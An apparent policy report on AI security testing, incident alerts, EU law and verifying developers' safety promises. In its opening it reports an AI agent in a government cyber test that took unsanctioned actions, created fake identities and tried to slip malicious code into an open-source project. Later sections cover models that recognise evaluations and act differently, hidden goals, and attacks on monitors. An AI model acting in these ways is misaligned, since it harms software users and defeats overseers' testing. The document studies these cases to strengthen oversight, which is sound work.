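UK AISI examined 122 test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, which could have spread it to everyone who used the software. The agent created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the affected users.

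These warnings travelled much faster than the Australian ones because the news didn't have to pass from a company to a foreign state. UK AISI ran the test, monitored its own network and belonged to the same government as the NCSC. No warning reached the maintainer in time, but the project was safe because a careful person looked at the code.

An alert on 28 July would therefore have come too late to prevent the attempt. An alert on 21 July might have helped, because UK AISI would have had four days to check what its agents could reach. The agents had no explicit instructions about what they must not do online, and a warning could have prompted someone to consider adding some.

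But the warning would have needed to explain the cause. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI arose from materially different failures, and that anyone who treats them as one problem will apply the wrong remedy. OpenAI did not publish its full review of its July incident, a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, until August. An alert in July could have included little more than a recommendation to check test environments, though that would still have been good advice.

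The Paris promises fit this case better than the other two. The UK, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, have all signed them. An alert would have been most useful to other institutes that test the same models with reduced safeguards. The Network already brings such institutes together, and a warning about how a test went wrong would not have required any of them to share secret results.

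In the technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, UK AISI says it can't tell to what extent Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real. An alert doesn't need to answer this question, because the maintainer faces the same malicious code whether or not the agent believed it was in a simulation.

### The PHP flaws: a leak before the repair

The October case involved flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. AI helped to find the flaws, but they were in ordinary software, not an AI system, and coordinated disclosure was the right channel.

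- **Before 21 October:** Security researchers audit PHP with OpenAI and Google models, find two critical flaws and report them. Word leaks before the repair is ready.
- **21 October:** PHP's developers release emergency fixes, as The Next Web described in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).
- **By 26 October:** Attackers have broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

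After the leak, website operators knew that something serious was wrong but could not yet install a repair. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). In July the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* had advised boards to accept brief outages so that their staff could repair flaws quickly. A short outage usually costs less than a break-in, but a hospital's booking system is harder to take offline than a news site.

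A rapid international alert before 21 October could have made things worse. Too many people already knew, and a message to response teams in dozens of countries would have made a leak much more likely. Once the secret was out, however, an official alert would have been valuable. Agencies could have confirmed that the danger was real, said when a fix was due and suggested temporary protection without describing the flaws. Small website owners, who have no contacts among security researchers, would have benefited most.

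### How widely to share an unrepaired flaw

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking details of a vulnerability before the fix is ready. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with ten recipients (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% with 100. Real recipients differ a great deal, but the calculation shows why developers hesitate to tell every friendly government in advance.

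Some governments that receive warnings about flaws also break into computers themselves. The United States and the UK have formal procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and it restricts what researchers may tell foreign organisations before a flaw is made public. In *Sleight of hand* (2023), Cary and Del Rosso concluded that these reports also reach China's civilian intelligence service. A worldwide alert system that included details of unrepaired flaws would therefore inform some of the most capable attackers.

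Secrecy is becoming less useful. If a researcher can find a flaw using a public model, an attacker may soon find it the same way. AI is also shortening the time between discovery and attack, as the Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned in June. Australia's cyber security minister, Tony Burke, put the time needed to exploit a flaw at about ten hours, down from about two and a half years. Even if his figure describes only the fastest attackers, it is much shorter than the 36 hours OpenAI's email waited in Services Australia's inbox.

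The number of flaws also limits how well countries can warn each other. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cites a report by Mozilla that Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. If Mozilla had sent 20 countries a separate advance warning about each one, their agencies would have received 5,420 messages. Agencies would soon stop paying attention to a system that sent alerts about everything, so governments need to agree on what is serious enough to send.

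The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already allows a national response team, in exceptional cases, to delay passing a report of a software vulnerability to other countries if wider sharing would create a security risk. Developers can also announce when they will release a fix and how severe the flaw is without describing the flaw, as the OpenSSL project, which maintains widely used encryption software, has done. Website operators can then have staff ready to install the fix, while attackers learn little except that a flaw exists.

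AI flaws need different disclosure timing. Prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so a rule that kept every successful attack secret until it was completely fixed could keep some secret forever. If a new kind of hidden instruction worked on an email assistant, the developer could first tell other developers whose models might share the weakness. Soon afterwards, it could advise customers to turn off risky permissions while still withholding the wording of the attack.

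Reports of harmful conduct by agents can usually be shared fastest. OpenAI could have told the Australian government on 12 August that one of its agents had entered a Medicare website, and sent the technical details of the flaw only to Services Australia. Other governments could have received the same short warning that day without learning how to get into the website.

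## When does a security test made in one country count in another?

Governments seldom have to accept a security test made in another country, and no international agreement yet obliges them to recognise one for an AI model. If UK AISI finds a model hard to attack, the developer can show the report to officials in Paris or Tokyo, but they will decide for themselves what it proves. Governments can still act on a foreign warning the day it arrives.

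A developer's obligations in a foreign market depend mainly on that market's law. The EU has detailed rules on AI security that also apply to foreign companies. Treaties on AI and cybercrime cover many more states but require very little testing. For firewalls, smart cards and similar products, about 30 countries already accept security certificates from abroad, and their system shows what governments would need in order to do the same for AI.

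### EU rules for foreign suppliers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Californian developer can avoid the Act's duties only by keeping its model and the model's output out of the EU. The Act exempts laboratory research and testing before release, and systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

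The EU AI Act's strictest testing duty for models applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, attack it in documented tests, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The European Commission's *Recital 114* says developers should do this work particularly before the first release, and can use their own staff or independent outsiders as testers.

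These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluation, order changes and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. UK AISI has no such right of access. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

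A foreign test can have some influence in the EU. Until the EU publishes a technical standard, developers may use a code of practice to show that they comply. The code of July 2025 asks signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no evaluator is available. A foreign institute could be such an evaluator. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the code as having "limited legal effect". Following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission can still find the evidence inadequate.

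Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or help run critical infrastructure, to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidential information. The article requires an "appropriate" level of security but doesn't define it numerically. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but until these exist, two providers can reasonably choose quite different tests.

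The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Most systems on sale by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

In most cases, the company also checks its own work. According to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), providers of tools for recruitment, education or policing assess themselves. A provider of biometric systems that does not fully apply the relevant standards must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has approved. Regulated products follow the procedures of their own sectors. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation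 Body, doubt that these procedures always suit the risks of AI.

Our email assistant would not normally be high-risk, so Article 15 would not protect its user. Article 55 helps only indirectly, since a hidden instruction in one person's mailbox is hardly a systemic risk. The Cyber Resilience Act fits better because it covers software and connected devices, including an assistant that users install, though generally not one that runs only on a website. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes that the Act's reporting duty already applies and that the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to meet basic security requirements, test their products regularly and fix flaws. The reporting duty also covers older products.

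| Rules | Who must test | Who checks | In force from | Maximum fine (the higher figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer | The Commission's AI Office | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 15: high-risk systems | The system's provider | Usually the provider itself; a notified body in some cases; mostly national supervision | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
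| Cyber Resilience Act: software and connected devices | The manufacturer | Usually the manufacturer itself; outside assessors for some sensitive products; national supervision | December 2027; reporting since September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

According to Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU Compliance Deadlines for Connected Product Manufacturers*, authorities can't fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning, although they still have to report.

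Before selling a foreign product, an importer must also check that the manufacturer has carried out the required assessment and that the product bears the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules. If an importer puts its own name on the product or modifies it substantially, the European Union treats the importer as the manufacturer. A French company that rebrands a British email assistant would therefore become responsible for testing it and reporting its flaws.

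One security test can count under two EU laws. A high-risk AI system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, though its provider must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. This was fairly easy to arrange because the same legislators wrote both laws. Recognition between countries is harder because each government has to trust assessors it doesn't supervise.

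### Treaties on AI and cybercrime

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and its signatories include the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it was not in force at the start of 2026.

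Of the three treaties, the convention comes closest to requiring tests. Parties must have measures to manage the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and these should require testing "where appropriate" before first use and after significant modifications. That would include a security test if, for example, an attacker could make a welfare benefits system reveal claimants' files. But each state decides when testing is appropriate. Each can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or to deal with companies by other means, and national security is exempt. The convention does not require states to test AI systems themselves or to accept test results from other countries.

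The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, also from the Council of Europe, has been in force since 2004 and has about 80 parties. They must make it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, interfere with data or supply tools for such offences. They must also help one another with investigations. If someone used a jailbroken model to break into a Norwegian hospital from abroad, the treaty could help Norwegian police obtain evidence, but it would not have required anyone to test the model beforehand.

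The UN adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect and was also not in force at the start of 2026. It requires states to punish similar offences and widens cooperation on electronic evidence, but contains no duty to test AI.

Good-faith researchers use the same methods as criminals, and neither cybercrime treaty gives researchers a general defence. The Budapest Convention protects people who make or possess attack tools for the "authorised testing or protection of a computer system", and the UN treaty has a similar exception. Both exceptions depend on authorisation, which independent researchers often don't have.

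A researcher's legal risk depends on the target. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and attacks it on her own computer isn't entering anyone else's system. If she tries to jailbreak a hosted model through her own account, she may be breaking the terms of use, and countries differ on whether that can make her access illegal. The riskiest of these experiments is sending a hostile email that makes a stranger's AI assistant forward private messages. Even if she only intended to warn the developer, she would have obtained someone else's data without permission.

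The UN convention's article on prevention suggests that states recognise the contribution of security researchers as far as national law permits, which gives no protection where national law is strict. During the negotiations, more than 100 researchers and civil liberties advocates asked for firmer safeguards. States can provide these themselves, as Belgium has since 2023. It lets researchers look for flaws without the owner's permission if they report what they find, avoid unnecessary damage and don't ask for payment that nobody has agreed to.

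The Cyber Resilience Act gives researchers more limited help. Anyone may report a flaw to a national response team, and the report alone does not increase their liability. But prosecutors may still ask how the researcher found the flaw. An agreement on cross-border testing would be more useful if it also protected the testers, because a researcher with permission under Belgian law could still face a complaint in the country where the server is.

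### How security certificates cross borders

Governments have accepted foreign security certificates for ordinary IT products since the late 1990s. They do so under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, named after the international standard that its members use for testing. Suppose a Canadian manufacturer wants to sell a firewall to the Japanese government:

1. The manufacturer writes down what the firewall protects, against which attacks, and in which version and configuration.
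2. An accredited laboratory, which the Canadian authorities have also approved, examines the design, tests the functions and looks for weaknesses. It follows a method that all members share.
3. Canada's certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
4. Japan accepts the certificate as if its own certification body had issued it. Japanese agencies remain free to buy a different firewall or to set extra conditions.
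5. Experts from other member countries periodically inspect the Canadian certification body to make sure that its standards haven't slipped.

Some members, including the UK since 2019, issue no certificates and only accept those from abroad. A country without laboratories can therefore benefit, which would appeal to the many governments that have no AI testers.

The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, and a higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. Members of the recognition agreement used to accept each other's certificates up to the fourth level. Since 2014 they have normally accepted them only up to the second, unless the laboratory tested the product against requirements that the members had jointly written for that type of product. They changed the rule because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. This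 narrowing came after more than a decade of practice, which suggests that trust between governments does not necessarily grow with time.

A certificate covers only the version the laboratory examined. When the manufacturer changes the product, it describes the changes and their likely effect on security. The certification body can extend the certificate after a minor change, but a major one requires a new evaluation.

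Some countries have simpler agreements for consumer devices. Singapore gives products such as routers and smart cameras a cybersecurity label with one to four stars, which show the product's level. Under a 2021 agreement, Finland accepts Singapore's label at level three or above, and Singapore treats the Finnish label as equal to level three. In 2022, Germany and Singapore agreed to match the German label with level two. Each country could keep its own scheme because the partners only had to agree on which levels corresponded.

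### Why AI models are harder to certify

A firewall's manufacturer can usually say which parts of the program an update changed. But when a developer retrains a language model, billions of parameters may change together, and nobody can identify a part that is certain to be as secure as before. Hosted models can also change without the customer noticing, since the developer may replace a filter or rewrite the standing instructions even if the weights stay the same.

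Open-weight models are easier to identify, because a laboratory can publish the hash of the file it tested. The result still applies only to that file in a similar set-up, since a buyer who retrains the model or gives it new tools is using a system the laboratory did not test.

Governments also haven't agreed on which attacks to use in tests. The Network's July 2026 guide leaves out red teaming, and CAISI's hijacking tests showed that how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the testers' skill. Under mutual recognition, a developer could send its model to a less skilled laboratory, get a better result and use it in every member country. Common Criteria members face the same problem and limit it through inspections and shared methods. For AI, inspectors would need to check how well a laboratory attacks models, perhaps by giving it a model with flaws they already know and counting how many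 it finds.

Official assessors are also few. In the EU, only designated bodies can carry out an outside assessment under the AI Act, and only for the types of system in their designation. The list of types adopted in July 2026 places AI agents under "emerging" technologies, so a body with expertise in medical software will not automatically be allowed to assess an agent. TechTarget reported that governments could start designating assessors for the Cyber Resilience Act on 11 June 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* summarises a European technical report that identifies gaps in existing certification schemes and difficulties with measurement.

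A foreign body can do this work only if its country has an agreement with the EU, under the European Commission's *Article 39*. The European Commission's *Recital 127* calls on the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries, but the 2020 EU-UK trade agreement contains no general arrangement of this kind. Even with an agreement, UK AISI may not want to certify systems, since it is a government research institute, not a commercial certifier. Issuing certificates would leave it less time to develop new attacks, and developers might become more careful about what they show it.

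Technical standards could allow a more modest form of recognition. The standards body ETSI turned a voluntary British code into baseline cybersecurity requirements in 2025, and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard's 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. Developers must test a system before releasing it, and should use independent testers with relevant skills. They must also treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

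Like the cyber agencies' guidelines, the ETSI standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks. But an auditor in Ottawa could check whether a developer keeps records, restricts access to its model and tests each major update. A British buyer could accept that audit even if the buyer and the auditor disagreed on how many successful jailbreaks are acceptable. The UK and Canada aim for something similar in their renewed partnership, but they haven't agreed to accept each other's test results.

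A company that follows the ETSI standard has useful evidence of care, but it doesn't get the legal presumption that it meets the EU's AI Act. This is because the European Commission asked two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that support the Act's high-risk rules.

Wider recognition also means that one laboratory's mistake can affect more countries. If 30 countries rely on the same laboratory and it misses an attack, all 30 may buy the vulnerable product. Separate tests are expensive, but they give each team a chance to find what the others missed. Governments could get much of the benefit of both approaches by sharing attacks and raw results while each draws its own conclusions.

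### Tested in London, updated and sold in Paris

Suppose UK AISI tests an American developer's model in January 2028, with the developer's consent. All 300 prompt injections fail, but the model completes a simulated attack on a company network. In February the developer retrains the model and releases version 2. A French company then uses version 2 in two new products it sells in Paris, an email assistant that customers install and a tool that ranks job applicants.

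| Who wants to rely on the London test | What it is worth | What version 2 needs |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Full value for version 1; a warning about version 2 | A new test, if the developer agrees to one |
| Model's developer, under Article 55 | Evidence for the AI Office about version 1 | Evidence that the old results still hold, or new tests |
| French company, for the applicant tool | Background information | Its own assessment of the tool under Article 15 |
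| French company, for the email assistant | Background information | Its own assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| French customer | Whatever its contract provides | Any further test that it can persuade the seller to accept |

An old test that found a dangerous ability is usually a better guide to the new version of a model than one that found a working defence. If version 1 could attack a company network, version 2 probably can too, unless the developer deliberately removed the ability. Testers in Paris should therefore take this result seriously even though it concerns an older version. Version 2 is less certain to have kept the resistance to prompt injection, because retraining can weaken a defence by accident.

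The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat later training by the same developer as part of the original model's lifecycle, so the AI Office does not necessarily count the update as a new model. The developer may not have to redo all its paperwork, but it must still evaluate and reduce risks. The AI Office can also demand access to version 2 and test it, whether or not the developer has given British testers access.

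The French company is in a weaker position because it is responsible for a model that it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. For the applicant tool, the amended AI Act requires the company and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs. This duty applies even if the model is open-weight, and breaching it has been on the list of infringements that can lead to a fine since July 2026. The company could use the agreement to ask for the London report, though UK AISI's terms might limit what the developer can share.

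Suppose the French company had assessed the applicant tool with version 1 and put it on the market in January, then switched to version 2. It would need a new assessment if the switch was a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A careful company would therefore plan for model updates from the start and write down which tests each new version must pass. It could then replace the model without repeating the whole procedure, as long as the tool still met the requirements.

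UK AISI's attacks could be more useful to French testers than its verdict. If UK AISI shared its 300 prompt injections, the French testers could run them against version 2 within days. If none worked, and the 300 were a random sample of attacks of that kind, the testers could be 95% confident that the success rate for such attacks was below about 1%. But the developer might have trained version 2 on those attacks after seeing the British results, so the French testers would also have to write new ones.

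## How can anyone check that the promises are kept?

The Paris signatories called verification urgent but made nobody responsible for it. Someone who wants to rely on a developer's security promises has to find out whether anyone tested the model, whether the test was good enough, whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether the developer fixed the flaws.

The table lists the available kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

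| Evidence | What it can show at best | Who provides it now |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer states publicly that it tested the model | Companies, under the Hiroshima framework and the Paris Call's disclosure promise |
| Limited outside access | An outsider attacked the model much as a customer could | Institutes and researchers; the Paris Call supports this "where appropriate" |
| Deep access | Testers attacked the model with its safeguards on and off | UK AISI and CAISI, while developers agree |
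| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders saw how the developer tests, monitors and repairs its models | A few companies, by their own choice |
| Audit | The developer's records match its promises | Auditors under a few laws, such as one in Illinois; no agreement between governments |
| Technical proof | The model that answers users is the one that testers examined | Researchers, in prototypes |

The order is only rough, because each kind of evidence suits some questions better than others. A technical proof can show which model is in use, but not how well that model was tested.

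### Did anyone test the model?

The largest international collection of self-reports comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since February 2025 the OECD has published companies' accounts of how they follow it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, companies answer structured questions based on the code's 11 actions. The first round produced 25 reports.

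In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler second version with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. Between 2 October and 19 November the OECD published 35 new reports, including those from Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. Mistral AI had pledged a report but was not on the list.

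According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. If the developer of our email assistant wrote that it attacks every new version before release, the OECD would publish the claim without asking for a test log.

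The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for giving false information or acting against its own report. But somebody else would normally have to discover the falsehood, and removal is a mild penalty because the OECD says a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The reports are still useful, because a company that has described its tests in public can't easily tell a regulator or customer something different later.

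Even a company that searches its own records in good faith can miss something important. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which its models had reached real computers, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, it noticed a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, in that set. Anthropic found the error because it was preparing for outside review, before METR had read anything. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

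An institute that tests a model can confirm that the test took place, if it is free to say so. An auditor can confirm this without repeating the test, by comparing the dates in the test logs with the release date and checking that the logs are for the released version. Whether a test took place is the easiest of the four questions to settle, and a government that wanted to make the Paris promises more reliable could start with it.

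### What a clean result proves

If 300 hostile emails all fail against the email assistant, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. This assumes that the emails are independent of one another and typical of those the assistant will receive. The testers can't exclude a rate just below 1%, at which an attacker who sent 10,000 emails would succeed about 100 times.

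Testers find the number of tries *n* needed for a stricter limit *p* by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Highest success rate still possible (95% confidence) | Tries needed, all unsuccessful for the attacker | Successes in a million attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
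| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |

Establishing a limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes more attempts against one model than the 464 participants in the email competition made against all 13 models combined. If one attempt succeeds, establishing the same limit takes about 474,000 attempts.

A program could write 300,000 hostile emails in a day, but most would be variations on a few tricks. If the 300 emails in our example consisted of 30 tricks in ten wordings each, and all wordings of a trick succeeded or failed together, the testers would in effect have made only 30 tries. The success rate could then be as high as 9.5%.

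The assumption of independence is even less accurate when attackers learn from earlier attempts. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to find an email that works. If that email keeps working, the attacker can resend it and succeed in all the remaining 9,900 attempts rather than 99. Attackers can also study their failures and improve, as CAISI and British testers did in their hijacking tests.

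Testers can allow for learning by measuring how long a skilled attacker needs. UK AISI did so for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. The time its experts needed rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* of December 2025. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. "Several hours of expert work" is more informative to a buyer than "no successes in 300 tries", because the buyer can compare it with the effort a criminal would think worthwhile. But the figure depends on how good the experts are, and an attacker with a newer AI model may be faster.

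### How much testers can see

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside testers reach a model through an API, the interface customers' programs use to send it requests. They may get an early version, but they don't see the developer's internal systems. Until recently, they also tended to arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out much earlier in their development. Apollo Research is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but its point about timing is correct.

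Deep access lets testers see behavior that safeguards would otherwise hide. In UK AISI's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The model ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the figure does not estimate how often a public product would do the same.

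Such tests need better security than ordinary ones. After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, began to monitor runs as they happened and reviewed the design of its tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of the work about two months after disclosing the incident. A government that wants deep access therefore has to pay for a secure place to use it, and a small institute might be wiser to borrow one from a partner.

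**Embedded evaluators** go further by working inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Inspectors have long worked this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

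In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days embedded at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

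Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. The developer would then publish which recommendations it meant to adopt, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board. The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally, so evaluators would not necessarily test whether our email assistant follows instructions from strangers. But their access could extend to the protection of model weights, which outsiders cannot examine through an API.

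### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. UK AISI calls it *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises an evaluation and changes its behaviour as a result. On 2 December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of a longer technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

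In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the British work. This does not mean that the model concluded each time that it was being tested, or that the suspicion changed its behavior. The figure may also not apply to other tests.

Two other percentages are easy to confuse with this one. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or higher, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about how, or how much, the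 behaviour changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts.

| Figure | Model | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Runs of one UK AISI test in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation |
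| 43% | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice, in a judge model's view |
| 29% | Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test |

The testers used different tests, so the rise from 29% to 96% is not a trend. Anthropic's own audits, which apparently all used the same method, found a smaller increase, from 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

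Suppose that in 96% of 300 clean runs, a model considered the possibility that it was being tested. In the worst case, its behaviour in those runs would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use. That would leave only 12 runs as evidence, and 12 clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to 22%, compared with 1% for all 300. The actual loss of evidence is probably much smaller, since a model can consider that possibility and then act as it always would. But unless someone measures the effect, nobody can say where the upper limit falls between 1% and 22%.

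Bad behaviour in a test loses less of its value as evidence than good behaviour does when the model thinks it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated UK AISI's July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do just as much damage as one that doesn't care about harm.

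Testers can make their tests more realistic, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies use models. They can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and report the difference, which would answer cheema's objection. For some properties, however, no number of conversations is enough. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They want testers to look inside the model as well, for example with probes, which are small programs trained to recognise patterns in its internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Using probes requires access to the model's weights and internal activity, which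 outside testers rarely have.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests are often adequate for narrower claims. For example, testers can check whether an email assistant forwards private mail when a stranger tells it to by watching what it does. The claim that a model has no hidden aim that it would pursue in some rare situation is not one of these narrower claims.

### Who evaluates the evaluators?

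In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. Later that month the think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), whose title states the main objection. The article is about how outsiders can make sure that the results of such access are useful. The investigation at OpenAI illustrates the problem, because an announcement that independent experts had spent six days on site would not have shown the public how little those experts could see.

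More than 100 researchers and practitioners, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had already set out what credible access would require. Their letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), contains five conditions:

1. **Independence.** No frontier company owns or governs the evaluators or does other significant business with them. Their pay doesn't depend on what they find, and they have the final say over their reports.
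2. **Several organisations.** Companies bring in evaluators with different expertise and views, and let them say where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the limits of their access. Companies may remove passages only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators keep their funding and don't face lawsuits for unwelcome conclusions.
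5. **Access.** They can use the same systems, data and premises as senior employees who assess similar risks, and talk to staff alone.

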